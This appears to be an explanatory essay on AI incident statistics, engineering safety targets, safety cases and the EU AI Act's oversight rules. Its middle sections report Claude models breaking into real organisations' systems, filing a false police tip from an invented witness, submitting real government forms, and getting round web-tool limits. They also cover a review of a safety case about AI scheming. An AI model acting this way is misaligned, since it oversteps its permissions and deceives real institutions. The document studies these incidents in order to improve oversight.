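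The number of incidents in the database triples, which suggests that agents have become more dangerous. Dividing by the number of tasks suggests that they have become three times safer. They have actually become 50 per cent more dangerous, but the database doesn't show this because journalists lost interest in ordinary incidents. An analyst with only the database cannot tell which of these three conclusions is true.

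In *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026) could check the database's record of driverless-car incidents against California's, because the state requires companies testing these cars to report every collision. From January 2019 to February 2025, the database had zero to four incidents a month, while the state had up to 22 collisions. The correlation between the monthly counts was only 0.12, where 1 would mean the two counts moved together perfectly. Allowing for late reporting raised it to no more than 0.20.

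They also used each set of data separately to sort the months into six phases, such as "rapid expansion". The two sets gave the same phase in 15.3 per cent of months, compared with the 9.7 per cent expected by chance. The press reports were therefore nearly useless for tracking changes in the number of collisions, even though each report might describe a real incident accurately.

To adjust for exposure, Abraham and colleagues divided the database incidents by the miles driven between December 2020 and November 2024. The raw count was flat, and the rate per mile fell. They take this as a sign that more driving, not greater danger, explains the number of incidents. But the evidence for the fall is weak, because a trend at least this strong would appear by chance about 27 per cent of the time if the true rate had not changed. The incidents also came from the press reports that had failed to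 match the state's records, so the falling rate might partly reflect falling interest in driverless cars.

For most uses of AI, nobody has a measure of use comparable to miles driven. Abraham and colleagues also studied deepfakes, which are fake images and recordings made with AI. They estimated exposure by counting the people who had bookmarked eight deepfake programs on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Bookmarks show interest in the software but not how many fakes each person makes, which could be one or ten thousand. The researchers conclude that incident counts alone cannot measure risk, and that experts who know how a technology is being used have to interpret the numbers.

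### Anthropic's search of its own records

AI developers have much better records than the press does, but they still have to search them. On 23 July 2026, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, began reviewing tests in which Claude had been asked to break into simulated computer systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how the review grew.

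The first scan covered about 141,000 transcripts, which are records of what a model did during a task. It found three incidents in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. Claude had been told during the tests that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the internet. In August, staff came across a set of transcripts that the scan had missed, which contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. An automatic filter picked out 9.2 million, which Claude reviewed. This search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

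Dividing incidents by transcripts gives 1 in 47,000 for the first scan and 1 in 120 million for the last. The models were equally dangerous in both, but the first scan covered tests in which Claude was asked to attack something and might have had internet access, while the last included vast numbers of transcripts from other kinds of task. To estimate how often Claude breaks into real systems when it can, an analyst would need to count only the runs in which it had the opportunity.

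The last scan found all four known incidents, which is encouraging, but a search that finds only half of such incidents would still have a 6 per cent chance of doing so. Anthropic also knew about these four when it designed the scan, and a Claude model reviewing other Claude models may share some of their blind spots.

Anthropic then looked for milder cases. Its *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) lists four kinds: running commands on a server through a software flaw, submitting sensitive forms on real websites, getting around a restriction to reach data, and using link-shortening services to evade limits on a web tool. Some of the websites belonged to American government agencies. Anthropic says the known cases had "minimal real-world impact".

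Claude Haiku 4.5 was doing example tasks on randomly chosen web pages when it reached a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder. It submitted a tip from an invented witness who remembered seeing someone nearby. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* reports that the model's instructions prohibited logging in and sharing personal information but did not cover submitting forms. The site marked the tip as spam, so no detective followed it up.

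The model sent the false tip to the police on 18 July. Anthropic discovered it on 28 September, 72 days later, and told the police on 7 October, according to PJ Media's *AI Filed 20 Visa Applications. Trump's White House Wants Answers* (2026). The police called the delay "unacceptable". Late discovery also distorts incident counts. A count made in August would have shown no false police tips in July, and the most recent months in any such record will look safer than they were until someone has searched them for incidents.

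Single cases were again more useful for finding the mechanism. Search Engine Journal reports that Anthropic describes most of the behaviour as persistence, in which Claude works around an obstacle instead of stopping. In one test, the practice copy of a government form failed to load, or the model closed it by accident, and the model submitted the real form. In another, Haiku 4.5 was supposed to stop before the final step but submitted several forms because it expected one more confirmation page. A designer can act on both cases without knowing how common they are, for instance by making sure a test cannot reach the real form.

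Some of Anthropic's repairs are more specific to these cases than others. Engadget's *Anthropic says its AI agents tried to break into government websites* quotes the company as having built tools to detect and block "the kinds of behaviors described" in the report. These tools may miss a workaround nobody has seen yet. Anthropic has also cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations, which protects outside websites from those tests whatever the model tries, but not from models that customers connect to the internet.

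These disclosures cannot show whether Anthropic's models behave worse than other companies' models. OpenAI has also reported incidents, but a company that searches hundreds of millions of transcripts for minor misbehaviour will find more incidents than a company that waits for complaints. The Business Times' *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites and fake police tip* reports that American officials responded by requiring AI companies to notify the people affected by such incidents. If companies comply, the number of known incidents will probably rise, even if the models become safer.

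## Deciding whether to operate without statistical proof

Regulators have to approve a new airliner before anyone can measure its accident rate. By the rule of three, it would take 3 billion failure-free flight hours to show that a failure happens less than once in a billion hours. Regulators approve airliners without this evidence, as other authorities do with reactors and nuclear weapons. They look mainly at how engineers designed and checked the system, and at whether critics can find a flaw in the argument that it is safe.

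### One in a billion

The best-known safety target in aviation is that a failure capable of destroying an airliner should happen no more than once in a billion flight hours. FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) traces the figure to the British regulators who certified Concorde:

1. In the 1960s, severe accidents happened about once in a million flight hours.
2. The regulators roughly estimated that a tenth of them came from faults in the aircraft's systems. For Concorde, they wanted such faults to cause less than one severe accident in 10 million hours.
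3. It was impractical to add up the probabilities of every possible fault. They assumed that an aircraft had at most 100 catastrophic "failure conditions", such as losing all flight controls, and gave each an equal share. That comes to one in a billion per hour.

The target applies to each failure condition, not to the whole aircraft. Suppose that 1,000 airliners each fly 3,000 hours a year for 30 years, or 90 million hours in total. A failure condition exactly at the limit has a 9 per cent chance of happening in that fleet. With 100 such conditions, the fleet could expect nine accidents. The FAA's verbal version of the target is that nobody should expect the failure during the working life of all aircraft of that type.

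Less severe failures have looser limits:

| Rating | Effects | Highest acceptable probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Major | Much smaller safety margins, possibly injuries | 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people, or a crew too overloaded to rely on | 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | 1 in a billion |

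An error in rating a failure's severity can matter more than any error in calculating its probability. Boeing rated a false activation of MCAS as "major", and on this scale a major failure is allowed to happen 10,000 times as often as a catastrophic one.

Since nobody can test for a failure rate of one in a billion hours, the FAA accepts other evidence. The most important requirement is that no single failure, however unlikely, may be catastrophic. A catastrophe then requires at least two failures, and engineers can often measure how likely each one is. For example, if there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that a backup has broken without anyone noticing, and the main part fails once in a million hours, the chance of losing both is one in a billion per hour. As with the pressure vessel, this works only if the failures are independent, so engineers must also look for shared causes such as a burst tyre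 or a maintenance error.

For complex software, developers show how they wrote the requirements, checked them and tested the program against them. This work, which the FAA calls "development assurance," doesn't produce a failure rate. The FAA expects more of it when a failure would be more severe.

The FAA does not consider it feasible to calculate the probability of crew errors. Instead, specialists judge whether pilots will notice a problem and have time to deal with it, and may test the hardest cases in a simulator. If they judge that pilots will, the analysis assumes the pilots respond successfully; otherwise, the manufacturer has to change the design or the task. This avoids guesses such as the 1 in 100 used for the MAX, but it effectively assumes that the probability of pilot error is zero. In a 2020 law passed after the MAX crashes, Congress also called for manufacturers to document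 pilots' response times clearly.

Even a calculated probability below one in a billion is not enough if experience shows that the failure can happen. For some equipment, such as emergency exits and lighting, the FAA requires particular design features or reliability tests instead of a calculated probability. Evacuations vary so much that it could not define scenarios for calculating the risk.

The FAA has kept the Concorde figures because aircraft designed this way have been acceptably safe in service. That record is good evidence for the whole approach, at least for designs that change slowly, but it does not show how much the figures themselves contribute to safety.

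### How much a company should spend

British employers have to keep risks "as low as reasonably practicable". In a 1949 case about a coal mine, a court explained that the owner must weigh the risk against the money, time and trouble needed to avoid it. The owner may leave out a safety measure only if these are grossly disproportionate to the risk.

The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, gives an example in HSE's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) checklist*. An explosion at a chemical plant would kill 20 people and injure 340. At 2003 values, HSE puts this harm at about £37 million. The explosion has a probability of 1 in 100,000 per year, and the plant will run for 25 years, so the benefit of removing the risk completely is

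£37.1 million × 0.00001 × 25 = about £9,300.

To allow for "grossly disproportionate", HSE multiplies this by ten. The company might reasonably have to spend up to £93,000.

That is a modest sum for preventing 20 deaths, and it depends on a probability that nobody has observed. If there is a 10 per cent chance that the analysts missed something and the true probability is 1 in 1,000, the average probability is 11 times their estimate, and the company should be willing to spend about £1 million.

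HSE therefore limits what a cost-benefit calculation can justify. A company must show how the result changes with the inputs. It cannot use the calculation to justify an intolerable risk or evidently poor engineering, or to avoid established good practice unless its alternative is clearly at least as effective. For example, an owner could not leave out a relief valve just because bursts seemed too rare to justify its cost.

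### Designs that need fewer estimates

Engineers can sometimes change a design so that an uncertain number no longer matters. For example, if the pump that supplies the pressure vessel cannot produce more pressure than the vessel can hold, a jammed feed valve cannot burst the vessel, whether or not the operator hears the alarm. Corrosion and fire can still burst it, but the engineers have removed one hazard instead of estimating how often three barriers will fail together.

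If engineers can't remove a hazard, they can limit the energy or authority available to a fault. A smaller vessel does less damage when it bursts. A narrower feed pipe makes the pressure rise more slowly, which might give the operator an hour to respond instead of a minute. Boeing's revised MCAS can push the nose down only once per event, which limits the harm from a false reading, whatever caused it.

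Engineers can also arrange for a failure to leave the system in a safe state. If electric power holds the feed valve open against a spring, a power cut or a broken wire will shut off the gas. But shutting off the nitrogen could let air into the tank of flammable material next door, so closing the valve is not always safe at that plant. An airliner cannot stop in the air, and a driverless car that stops on a freeway can cause a crash.

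### Keeping a nuclear weapon from going off

Nuclear weapon designers cannot learn from a series of accidents, and they rely heavily on this kind of design. The US Department of Defense limits the chance of a nuclear detonation before a weapon receives the signals that enable and arm it. The limit is one in a billion over the weapon's lifetime in normal conditions, and one in a million in an accident such as a plane crash, a fire or a lightning strike.

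Sandia National Laboratories (2011), which designs the safety components of American weapons, lists three principles:

- **Isolation:** a barrier keeps energy away from the parts that set off the explosion.
- **Incompatibility:** the barrier opens only for a unique form of energy or signal, one that an accident is very unlikely to imitate.
- **Inoperability:** if an accident is severe enough to threaten the barrier, some part that the weapon needs in order to detonate fails first.

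No barrier in a nuclear weapon survives unlimited heat, so designers include a vital component, called a weak link, that fails at a lower temperature than the barrier. In a fire, the weapon stops working before the barrier gives way. Engineers therefore need to know which part fails first rather than how often bombers catch fire, and they can study the order of failure by heating the parts without detonating anything. Jason Weaver, an engineer at Sandia, describes how such passive features let designers claim probabilities of one in a million or one in a billion with no underground tests and only limited non-nuclear ones. These figures still depend on the barriers failing independently.

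*Chasing the Black Swan* (Jones, 2023) considers what to do about flaws that nobody has found. Jones works at the Atomic Weapons Establishment, which makes Britain's warheads. Some dangers are familiar but underestimated, and others are known to specialists elsewhere. The hardest to deal with are those that nobody knows about, because engineers don't know where to look.

One of Jones's examples is the plot of the 1964 film *Fate Is the Hunter*. A bird disables an airliner's engine, and the jolt spills the captain's coffee into an unsealed equipment box, which stops the other engine. The captain tries to land on a beach and hits a pier that a contractor should have demolished the week before. An analyst would be unlikely to have listed spilled coffee as a hazard, but a sealed box would have kept it out even if nobody had foreseen the spill.

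Jones prefers barriers that protect against unforeseen causes. The best depend on the laws of physics or chemistry, and engineers should keep electronics and software out of the main safety argument. Procedures that rely on people are the least preferred. Two people who check the same thing are seldom independent, and Jones cites the unauthorised transfer of nuclear warheads between two American air bases in 2007 as an example. Jones also wants only a few strong barriers that work on different principles, because each added barrier makes the system harder to understand. Sagan's example of the B-52 at Thule shows how an added safeguard can create the same danger.

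Jones thinks analysts still need to calculate the risk, because society wants to know whether it is tolerable. But the calculation can include only what they understand. Past success adds little evidence of safety. In 1907 the future captain of the Titanic told a newspaper, "I never saw a wreck and have never been wrecked". Jones accepts that Britain's record of no major accidents comes nowhere near proving that its warheads meet their safety targets.

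The remaining protection is organisational. One group argues that the system is safe, an independent group attacks that argument, and a third decides whether to operate. After the decision, a fourth keeps looking for problems, with no fixed task. Jones admits that this search can look like a waste of money, and gives no firm rule for when to stop, only that the effort should match the possible harm. Outsiders can't judge how well the arrangement works because much of the evidence is secret.

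Other industries can copy only part of this. Designers can block nearly every signal to a warhead because it is supposed to do nothing almost all the time, but an airliner has to act constantly. Its designers can block single dangerous actions, such as reversing thrust in the air, but the block on reverse thrust also stopped the pilots on the wet runway from using the reversers when they needed them.

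### From claim to objection

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. A short one for the pressure vessel, after the company has given the alarm its own sensor, might go like this:

- **Claim:** at this plant, the vessel will burst less than once in 5,000 years.
- **Argument:** a burst requires a jammed feed valve, a missed alarm and a stuck relief valve, and these failures are independent.
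- **Evidence:** maintenance records, trials with operators and 1,000 tests of relief valves.
- **Objection:** the workshop tested new valves, but the valve on this vessel has spent six years in salty sea air.

The objection is useful because it applies to a particular step in the argument. The company can test old valves, restrict the claim to newer ones, or accept the doubt and explain why it is tolerable. If it does none of these, the 1,000 tests do not support the claim.

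A safety case can also become a paperwork exercise. In 2006 an RAF Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The aircraft had a safety case, but an official review in 2009 found that the people who prepared it had assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway and had missed the main dangers.

### The review of Google DeepMind's case

In 2025 Google DeepMind published a safety case for its AI model Gemini 2.5 Pro. The claim was that the model could not cause severe harm through scheming, which means secretly pursuing goals that its developers do not want. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, assessed it by the standards of safety-critical industries. The table shows the main steps:

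| DeepMind's claim | DeepMind's evidence | The reviewers' objection |
|---|---|---|
| Severe harm would require both exceptional stealth and an understanding of the model's own situation | Published research and analysis of possible threats | Ordinary mistakes have caused great damage without any stealth |
| People under normal oversight cannot cause severe harm | A short comparison with company employees | DeepMind does not say what the oversight consists of |
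| The model lacks the necessary abilities | Its results on test tasks | The tasks say little about real use |

To support the first objection, the reviewers cite a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike, which crashed 8.5 million Windows computers in July 2024. They also cite Knight Capital, a trading firm that lost more than $460 million in 45 minutes in 2012 after installing faulty code. Knight Capital's loss falls short of their own $1 billion threshold for severe harm. Both failures were accidents, so DeepMind could reply that its case is about deliberate scheming. But the CrowdStrike failure contradicts the general premise that normal oversight of people is enough to prevent severe harm.

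The objection about human oversight is harder to answer. DeepMind compared the model with employees, whom managers and colleagues already watch. The reviewers could not tell who would check the model's work or how widely the company would use it. "Internal deployment" might mean a few teams or all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. An AI model can produce more work than people can read, and its copies may all make the same mistake. The people checking its work may be rushed, tired of alerts or too trusting. Without a description of the oversight arrangement, nobody can estimate how often that oversight would fail.

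The reviewers also objected to relying on product testing alone. In aviation, nuclear power and medical devices, regulators also want evidence about the development process and the organisation. For an AI company, that might include who has the power to stop a release and what happens after a failed test. Such evidence would help, but it may prove less than it does for aircraft software, because aviation developers can trace each requirement to the code that implements it. Nobody can yet do that for the billions of numbers in a trained model.

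Barrett and colleagues did not show that Gemini 2.5 Pro was dangerous. They spent about four person-months on the review, had little contact with DeepMind, and deliberately looked for reasons to reject the case. They were unsure whether DeepMind had used the case to make a decision or published it as research, and they applied the stricter standard. They praised DeepMind for setting out its argument clearly enough to criticise.

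### What Article 14 requires

The European Union's AI Act makes human oversight a legal duty for "high-risk" AI systems, such as those used in hiring or policing. Under European Commission's *Article 14*, companies must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people assigned to this must be able to:

- understand the system's abilities and limits, and notice when it malfunctions;
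- remain aware that they may rely on it too much;
- interpret its output correctly;
- ignore, override or reverse that output;
- stop the system safely.

When a system identifies people remotely from their faces or other physical features, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. The law allows exceptions for policing, border control, migration and asylum.

None of this applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), published in July, amended the Act to postpone these rules, partly because the technical standards were late. The law firm VdA gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products. The amendment also moved machinery out of the full high-risk rules, with equivalent requirements to follow under the separate machinery law by August 2028 (*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744,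 Articles 2 and 3*). Aircraft and cars likewise have their own safety laws, so Article 14 will not apply to them directly.

### A supervisor in name only

A law like this gives somebody the authority to stop the machine and requires the designer to provide the information and controls needed to do so. People sometimes rescue a system from a situation that nobody planned for, as at Fukushima. Without the law, a company under commercial pressure might remove the supervisor as soon as the automation worked well on ordinary days.

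The objection is that a company can satisfy the rule with a supervisor who has no real chance of preventing harm. Gaube and colleagues warn that poorly designed oversight creates an illusion of control, in which people are responsible but lack the power to act. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", because they absorb the blame for an accident as the front of a car absorbs the impact.

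After the Tempe crash, prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against Uber. They charged the test driver, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. The blame was only partly misplaced, since the driver's distraction was the probable cause of the crash, though Uber's weak supervision contributed.

A nominal human supervisor can also make a system more dangerous by replacing a better safeguard. Suppose an AI system makes 100 dangerous mistakes in a million tasks, and an automatic check stops half of them. If the company replaces the check with a reviewer who is so overloaded that they catch only one in ten, the number of mistakes that get through rises from 50 to 90.

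Article 14 of the AI Act requires "effective" oversight, but it sets no minimum share of errors that the supervisor must catch. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the law, by focusing on the companies that provide the systems, does not adequately address how design and working conditions cause over-reliance. A reviewer who understands over-reliance but has only 15 seconds for each decision will still miss errors.

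This argument supports testing supervisors rather than removing them. A company could insert known errors into the normal workload, as airports do with pictures of weapons in baggage scans, and count how many the supervisor catches in the time available. If the supervisor catches too few, the company would have to add another barrier or restrict what the system can do. Such tests are less informative about very rare errors, but they would quickly identify a supervisor who can catch almost none.

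### The cost of waiting

Demanding more evidence can also kill people. Suppose that a country has 40,000 road deaths a year, roughly as many as the United States, and that driverless cars could take over a tenth of the driving. If they have 20 per cent fewer fatal crashes than human drivers, each year of delay leads to 800 deaths that they would have prevented, but if they have 20 per cent more, approving them adds 800 deaths a year.

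A regulator who is 80 per cent sure that the cars are safer can expect approval to save 480 lives a year on average (0.8 × 800 − 0.2 × 800). With several thousand deaths a year to compare, the regulator would also soon discover a mistake and could withdraw the cars. Expanding the fleet in stages would further reduce the harm from a mistake. Waiting for near certainty would be more dangerous here, even though the public would probably blame the regulator more for a crash than for a delay.

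The harm from waiting depends on what people use in the meantime. If the FAA had grounded the MAX after the Lion Air crash, most passengers would have flown on other airliners with a better record. Grounding it would have cost the airlines a great deal of money but probably caused few deaths. People who can't take a safer driverless car will mostly drive themselves. If a country delays a reactor and burns coal instead, the air pollution kills people every year.

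Delay can also keep a better barrier out of use, such as the newer collision-avoidance system that performed well in the NTSB's simulation of the Washington collision. Regulators have good reasons to test such a system carefully, but airliners keep flying with the older one during the testing.

The case for early approval is weaker when a single failure could kill a very large number of people. A 1 per cent yearly chance of an accident that killed 50,000 people would mean 500 deaths a year on average, more than the 480 lives saved by the driverless cars. Cars probably could not cause a disaster of that size. With a system that could, the regulator might see many years of lives saved before the accident, and withdrawing the system afterwards would be too late.
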